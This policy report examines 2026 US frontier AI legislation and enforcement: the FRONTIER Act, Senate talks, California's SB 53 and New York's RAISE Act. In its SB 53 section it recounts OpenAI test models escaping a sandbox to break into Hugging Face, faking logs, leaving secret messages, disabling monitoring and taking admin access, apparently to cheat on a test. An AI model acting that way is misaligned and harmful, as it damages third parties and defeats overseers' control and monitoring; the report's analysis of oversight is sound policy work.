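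Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, a significant sum that a company in the top tier could still afford. Federal prosecutors could collect the fines, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers training and internal use, which the White House's voluntary review barely covers. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and willful defiance could lead to up to ten years in prison. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, and then a final order for 90 days at a time, with written reasons. A developer could demand a hearing within the department and challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

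This procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. It looks like a response to events like the June suspension of Anthropic's models, but the protection is limited. Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary had issued a final one, and only final orders would have to be made public. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so one like it could begin and end under a provisional order without a judge or the public seeing the reasons. Congress would get a copy within three days, which is an improvement. An official might also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction.

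The effect on state law is narrower than in June but would last longer. States could no longer impose their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they would keep their powers over child safety, consumer protection and the use of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The three-year limit is gone, so these restrictions on states would stay in place until Congress changed the law.

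The bill could also temporarily leave large developers with fewer legal obligations than they have now. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and Commerce would have six months to set up incident reporting.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters got from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged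 unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also preempt state AI laws.

| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcer | Sanction | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Safety framework, licensed outside checks, incident reports | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day | Bars laws on model development for three years |
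| FRONTIER Act | Similar duties, scaled to the developer's size | Commerce; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day per violation; suspension of a model | Bars state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senate talks | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government; details unsettled | Blocked release | Overrides state AI laws |

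In theory, a duty of care and a power to block releases would constrain developers more than any state law based on disclosure, because releasing a dangerous model could itself breach the duty.

The talks stalled before any bill became public. Cruz had already canceled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Cruz and Klobuchar both expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The main known dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Those terms would determine whether the bill constrained developers, so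 the disagreement was probably about substance as well as timing.

The House was not moving much faster. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. If so, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call a few months earlier for the government to have the power to block releases.

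### Is one national rule better?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue for preemption in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Trahan says developers need "a single, clear national standard to build on", and that the bill protects the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, says the country needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

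The complaint about cost has some merit. Two state laws can both require incident reports but define an incident differently, so a company may need lawyers to work out which events it must report in each state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states disagree on key definitions and on whom their rules should cover.

But the argument is much weaker for frontier developers than for AI companies in general. Only three states have enacted frontier laws, and those laws cover much the same subjects. The sponsors don't estimate the cost of complying with them, and it probably matters little to a company that spends billions on AI. A start-up selling hiring software in every state has a better complaint, but the FRONTIER Act would not help it, because the bill leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI. The argument about competition with China is weak too. If three sets of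 reports would make America lose its lead, a federal regime with audits and emergency shutdowns should worry the sponsors more.

Defenders of state laws mostly point to Congress's failure to act. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded to the June draft by calling preemption a "generational mistake". He said that states had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." CSIS adds the traditional argument that states can be "laboratories of democracy", trying out different rules before the country settles on one.

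The June draft arguably failed Steinhauser's test, since it would have preempted state rules that it did not replace. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing, and it would probably constrain developers more than the state laws do if the administration were willing to use it. That is a big condition, because licensing verifiers and issuing emergency orders would both depend on a Commerce Department that answers to the president. State attorneys general could still sue over missing reports, but they could not order a shutdown, and state legislatures could not pass stricter rules if federal officials lost interest. For now, the state laws are the only American statutes that specifically bind frontier developers on catastrophic risk, so keeping them would be better than replacing them with a federal law that nobody enforces.

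### After the midterms

Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that this will not end the patchwork of state laws, but think it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline, will also have to be introduced in the new Congress. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline on November 19, according to a release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

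The new Democratic majority's main power is to block legislation. Democrats will chair the committees and decide what goes into the budget and defense bills, so another attempt to add preemption to those bills without offering concessions would probably fail. They can also summon executives and demand documents without Trump's consent, which would help outsiders see what developers are doing.

Passing a law is much harder, because Trump can veto any bill until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, far more seats than Democrats will have. Most bills will also still need 60 votes in the Senate. A federal law on frontier AI therefore needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes, and preemption is the obvious thing for Democrats to offer in exchange. Democrats disagree about whether to offer it, as the reaction to Trahan's draft showed. Meanwhile, the December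 order remains in effect, and the administration can keep suing states and threatening their grants without asking Congress.

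## California's SB 53 and the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

California's SB 53, the first American law written for frontier developers, took effect on January 1, 2026. That July, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Supporters of such laws had warned of similar accidents for years, but state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this one.

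### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, to regulate frontier developers. His first attempt, SB 1047, was a stronger bill. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required developers to work out whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, get a yearly audit from an outside firm, and have a kill switch.

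OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). But the industry was divided. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, lists "a host of tech companies" and labor organizations among the supporters. The opponents at that stage were a technology lobby group called the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. Eight members of Congress from California later wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

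Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That is an argument for a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models and requires less of their developers. Industry opposition probably explains his decisions better than the veto message does, since KQED reports that he signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome that opposition.

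Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He then dropped the audits and the kill switch and wrote a bill about transparency.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This is the threshold from Biden's executive order, except that SB 53 also counts the computing power a developer spends on modifying the model later. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

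- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
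- report any critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within a day if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, covering facts such as its release date and intended uses. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

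The framework matters most, because it is where a developer says what it will do about a dangerous model. The statute requires the framework to address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and what it does about models that might get around oversight during internal use. But the law sets no minimum standard on any of these, and the state does not approve the framework. A developer could therefore comply while promising very little. One that makes ambitious promises takes on a legal risk that competitors that promise less avoid, which creates a perverse incentive to promise less.

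Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. The law does not let the state delay a release, order a test or shut a model down.

Anyone can check for a breach by comparing a developer's published framework with its published transparency report. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year. So if a developer reports that it lost control of a model, the public may learn months later only that an unnamed company had an incident.

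Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, one of the three state laws that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to displace. The Next Web describes the Illinois and New York laws as stricter than California's and reports that OpenAI supported both. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

### The breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking real systems and was running them in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, after inferring that the company might have the answers to the test.

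The attack involved hundreds of agents, meaning copies of the models working on their own over many steps; Mission Local reports about 700. It lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". The models had also used other people's accounts on four other online services.

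Nobody is known to have been hurt. The models seem to have been trying only to cheat on a test, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it. This is only partly reassuring, because it means a fairly trivial goal was enough to lead to a serious attack on a third party.

OpenAI and the state give different accounts of how the company found out. In its July post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later, and that it had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. The difference matters legally because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report.

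Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Why the state did not count it

On August 10 the privacy committee of the California Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local recounts. SB 53 gives four definitions of a critical safety incident, and an event has to meet only one of them:

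1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and there were no known injuries.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The statute defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, so their conduct fits the definition well. The damage was apparently nowhere near the required scale.
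3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again there was no known injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

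Snow's conclusion is easy to accept on the first three, but harder on the rule about deception, because that rule doesn't require anyone to be hurt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and published a report with them in late August. According to Mission Local, the report described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. The report came out about two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs when he testified.

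SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so on a strict reading the exclusion may not apply. KQED read the exclusion more broadly, reporting in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It also observed that the models "were told to hack" and "were not told to leave the building".

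The state could still rely on the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute does not explain. One could argue that the incident fell short because models cheating on a test came nowhere near killing 50 people, or that it qualified because hundreds of agents had escaped, cooperated and covered their tracks, which makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer makes this judgment first, since it usually knows about the deception before anyone else. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

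A clearer test of this rule may already have happened. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If these agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations could not apply. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because the reports are confidential.

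Legislators had narrowed the definition before they passed the bill. A California Assembly analysis records that amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* listed the duty to report hacking among the provisions that legislators had weakened. That duty apparently concerned outsiders hacking into a developer's models, though, so a stronger version might not have helped in July. The final text covers cyberattacks by a model separately, under catastrophic risk, and counts them only if they cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

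The Office of Emergency Services defended the law by telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is reasonable for incidents such as an employee falling for a phishing email, which a catastrophic-risk law shouldn't cover, but it is a weak defense when the company's own models carry out the attack.

### What OpenAI did anyway

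OpenAI took several steps that SB 53 did not require. It named itself as the source of the attack and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. It deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, a research prototype, and barred its researchers from accessing it. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and published its detailed findings on August 26.

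The Next Web reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Earlier that month the company had also slowed the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, over critical cyber risk. Astra came out in early September.

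These decisions about training and release go further than anything SB 53 could have ordered, but they are poor evidence that American institutions constrain developers. No law or official is known to have required the pauses, and OpenAI could end them whenever it liked. The company may have been trying to avoid lawsuits or action by regulators, but it also had its own reasons to pause, because it had lost control of its models and did not fully understand why.

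Some observers were more skeptical of OpenAI's motive. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI can advertise how frighteningly good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only the leading companies are in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

The outside investigation had a similar weakness because OpenAI decided what the investigators, METR and Redwood, could look at. They covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, though the company had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but told Mission Local that it said little about "OpenAI's organizational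 failures". The investigators could find out what the models had done, but someone with legal powers would have to find out what the managers had known.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to require better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. According to The Next Web, no other major laboratory had yet asked for changes to the law.

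SB 53 already covers unreleased models to some extent. Its incident rules apply to any frontier model, released or not, and the incident reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved. The breach fell outside the law mainly because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's proposal would cover such breaches by defining a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face attack almost exactly.

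It would fit other cases less well. The state's complaint alleges that swarms of experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. That episode had no third-party victim, so it would apparently fall outside OpenAI's definition. Yet models that can take over their developer's systems are arguably more worrying than models that steal test answers, because the developer would use those systems to shut the models down.

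The proposal reached Sacramento in the final days of the legislative session, and there is no sign that it passed. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendment failed. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, but called OpenAI's statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, criticized the industry as a whole more bluntly. Less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for rules had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

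### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Anyone can check the allegation against documents OpenAI has published. In May, the company published the framework that SB 53 requires, called the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits OpenAI to assessing each new model on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In each category, OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three, and each tier has its own precautions. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July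 and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the safety documents published with them assigned any tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of how it manages serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

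This defense is plausible for some of the categories. OpenAI did assess Astra's hacking ability and rated it "critical", the highest level in the older framework. If the substance is the same, a missing tier number is arguably a technicality. The defense is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI never made that assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it made one but did not publish the results, it seems to have broken the rule on transparency reports, which must summarize the results of assessments under the framework. The timing is also awkward, because two of the three releases came out after OpenAI's agents had begun escaping from their test environment.

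SB 53 deserves some credit because it let a small nonprofit compare two public documents and identify what looks like a violation of the law, which the voluntary commitments of 2023 did not allow.

The penalty is the law's weak point, because three violations at the maximum would cost OpenAI $3 million. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million, this would be 0.6% of a year's revenue, or about two days' sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, and at that rate $3 million is 0.015% of a year's revenue, or about 80 minutes' sales.

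The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a prosecutor might try to charge each missing tier separately. Three releases with four categories each would make twelve violations, with a maximum fine of $12 million, or a little over five hours of revenue. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 does not multiply the fine by the number of days a violation lasts. A company that thought a proper assessment would delay a major release by even a day could easily decide to pay the fine instead. It might worry more about bad publicity or an angry regulator than about the fine.

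### Enforcement since the breach

No developer is known to have been penalized under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law had been in force for more than seven months by then.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has pursued OpenAI by other means. His office opened a formal investigation into the breach and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Members of Congress had also demanded records, with little success, and the Federal Trade Commission was conducting its own inquiry. A coalition of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI, saying the company might have broken consumer-protection and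 data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint's cover page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that the testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone reports.

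The choice of laws makes sense because a court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to end it, while the only sanction in SB 53's rules for developers is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 explicitly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so Bonta doesn't have to choose between the two laws. He also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. If those policies include its published framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53 later.

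The case also shows how hard it is to get information from a developer, even with a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with blog posts, information that was already public and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give the second claim some support, though it is not reassuring if the problem is widespread.

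Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, have sued several AI developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The plaintiffs could not sue for SB 53's penalties, which only the attorney general can seek.

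Both suits are only weeks old. If Bonta wins, a court could make OpenAI change how it tests its models, which would be a much clearer constraint than anything SB 53 has produced. That constraint would rest on general laws that legislators did not write with AI in mind.

### Would the stronger bill have worked better?

The most careful defense of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence. The report argues that AI changes so fast that a detailed law may lock in the wrong rules, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence behind them. The government checks their claims and uses what it learns to write better laws. The report calls the law "a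 critical first step" and accepts that more should follow.

Since finishing their work on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Their field overlaps heavily with the companies and the agency the report discusses, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

Wiener seems to have become less confident in his own law. He told KQED in July that it was still strong, but by September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it had several ways to trigger state involvement. He told Mission Local that critics had called people like him doomers, and "It turns out we were right". Calvin thinks the earlier bill would have required audits and obliged developers to prevent this sort of loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimates that it would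 have sped up state policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, don't regret doing so, and Khanna still thinks the federal government should do the regulating.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. The models escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about, and a yearly audit might well have missed it too. A kill switch is useful only once someone realizes it is needed, which apparently took OpenAI days. The bill's testing requirements could even have encouraged this kind of experiment, since OpenAI was trying to measure a dangerous capability when it lost control. An auditor might, however, have noticed the pattern of warning signs that the state says OpenAI missed for weeks. An auditor with a legal mandate could also have asked the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask.

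So Wiener's case is stronger on oversight than on prevention. But SB 53 is also supposed to provide oversight, and here the Carnegie defense is weak by its own standards. The breach was probably the most informative loss-of-control incident anyone had disclosed, and the state's reporting system collected nothing from it. The evidence came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, investigators OpenAI had chosen, and later Bonta's subpoenas. *Trust but Verify* does concede that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

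Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. However, the department's review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July, so legislators will have to fix that definition without a recommendation from the department.

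## New York's RAISE Act and the AI super PACs

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill on frontier developers than the law California enacted that September. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then got legislators to replace nearly all of it with California's text. When Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, ran for Congress, a group funded by AI investors and OpenAI's president spent millions to stop him, and a rival group with backing from Anthropic spent more to help him. Developers and their investors were working hard to influence the same elected politicians through whom, the accountability argument assumes, voters influence developers.

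### What the legislature passed

Bores, a member of the State Assembly, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The State Senate's first version, from March 2025, required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Legislators dropped both provisions before the final vote.

The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. A company of this kind had to:

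- write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and show the attorney general a nearly complete version on request
- keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- not deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

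The last duty mattered most, and SB 53 has nothing like it. The attorney general could have sought an injunction to stop a release that violated it. The Act also counted a company's own use of a model, other than for training or evaluation, as deployment, so the ban would have covered some dangerous models that never reached a customer. The Act did not define unreasonable risk, so the state and the developer would probably have fought over that in court.

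### What Hochul changed

A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it afterwards. In early December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire Act with language from SB 53, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Ten days of negotiation restored a little of the original.

Hochul signed the June text on December 19, with a memo setting out the agreed changes. The memo criticized the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The State Senate approved the replacement 58 to 1 in January, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

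| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if training cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
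| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even without harm | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final text, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), also drops the attorney general's power to seek an injunction under the Act. It defines a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, but a developer must still send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, as in California.

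The new definition of an incident probably weakened the Act more than any other change except the loss of the ban. Under the June text, developers would have had to report events such as the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of its controls if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final Act copies California's four definitions, three of which require actual harm.

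The June text would have taken effect in mid-March 2026, almost four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Those models did things no user had asked for and got past OpenAI's controls, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach to New York within three days. It could have argued that the breach didn't show an increased risk of critical harm, but the absence of injuries would not have exempted it from reporting. The final Act has the same gap that kept the breach out of California's reporting system, and it doesn't apply until January 1, 2027.

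New York kept some advantages over California. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter, and it starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that ignored clear warning signs would find it harder to claim that the clock had not started. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

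Large developers must also file a statement of basic facts, such as who owns them, with the new office before they can operate a frontier model in New York. This is only a little like a licence, because the office does not judge the model and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### Who lobbied for the changes

The negotiations were private, so no public record shows who asked for each clause. The industry mainly asked for a veto. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Hochul to reject the bill, and Bores said that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been calling legislators about it, according to National Law Review. Two other industry groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, also wanted a veto, and the Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", as quoted in Transformer's *An intense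 battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, ran the most visible campaign. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the network planned to spend a six-figure sum on warnings about New York's AI bills. By December it had spent more than $300,000. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press (2026) that texts and online ads warned that the Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". He also said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

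For individual clauses, there is mostly indirect evidence:

- **California's wording.** Gounardes says Hochul's office insisted on it. A Tech:NYC representative had said publicly that the group wanted the Act to look more like California's law, according to Dayen, who edits The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. But Lapowsky's sources say that Tech:NYC preferred some of the Act's original language, and that Hochul's draft went beyond what the group had requested.
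- **The revenue threshold.** This mainly helps young laboratories that have raised a lot of money but sell little, which are the kind of company venture capitalists invest in. That gives investors a motive, though nobody has shown that they asked for it.
- **Smaller models trained on larger ones.** Legislators wrote this clause partly to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. No lobbyist is known to have opposed it, and it may have disappeared simply because California's law had no equivalent. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said.

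Hochul was also raising money for re-election. Ron Conway, a technology investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her. So did supporters of the bill, including Bores, whose event raised nearly $250,000. A spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions". Since both sides raised money for her, the donations alone can't explain the outcome.

There was a respectable argument for matching California, since the same few companies have to comply with both laws and identical definitions save them some work. In its comparison of the state laws, AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But the ban on unreasonably risky releases was a general standard, so it would have gone out of date more slowly than a list of technical requirements. Hochul's complaint was almost the opposite of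 AEI's, that the bill was too vague. She could have fixed that by defining an unreasonable risk, but the final Act has no such standard.

The public had given her little reason to weaken the bill. San Francisco Public Press reports that polls showed 84% of New Yorkers supported it, and that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favor.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The frontier laboratories' totals are growing quickly from a low base. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, and lobbied on issues including export controls,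 cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

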